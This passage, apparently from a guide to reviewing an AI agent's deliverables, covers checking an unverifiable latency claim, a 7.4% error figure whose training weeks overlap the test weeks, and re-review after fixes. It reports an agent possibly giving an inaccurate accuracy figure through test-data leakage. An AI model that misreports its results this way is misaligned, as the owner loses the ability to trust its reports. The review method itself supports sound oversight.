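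| "The API answers in under 100 milliseconds on your server" | A subagent made the measurement, and its transcript is missing | The measurement may be correct, but the reviewer has no access to the server | Cannot be determined | The owner times some requests on the server |

The error figure is the easiest of these to misjudge. Developers often test a model on weeks they held back, then retrain it on all the data before delivery. The final training command would then read the last four weeks too, but the 7.4% would still be a valid estimate. The reviewer can rule out this explanation only by checking the order of the commands in the transcript.

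The agent never mentions in the transcript that the training weeks overlap with the test weeks, so the reviewer cannot determine whether it knew the claim was false. The owner can still prevent a repeat by asking for the training and test periods next to every accuracy figure.

The reviewer puts off testing the agent's own tests until the forecasts have moved to SQLite. When the corrected version arrives, the reviewer starts again from step 1, because the agent may have changed other files while fixing the two faults.
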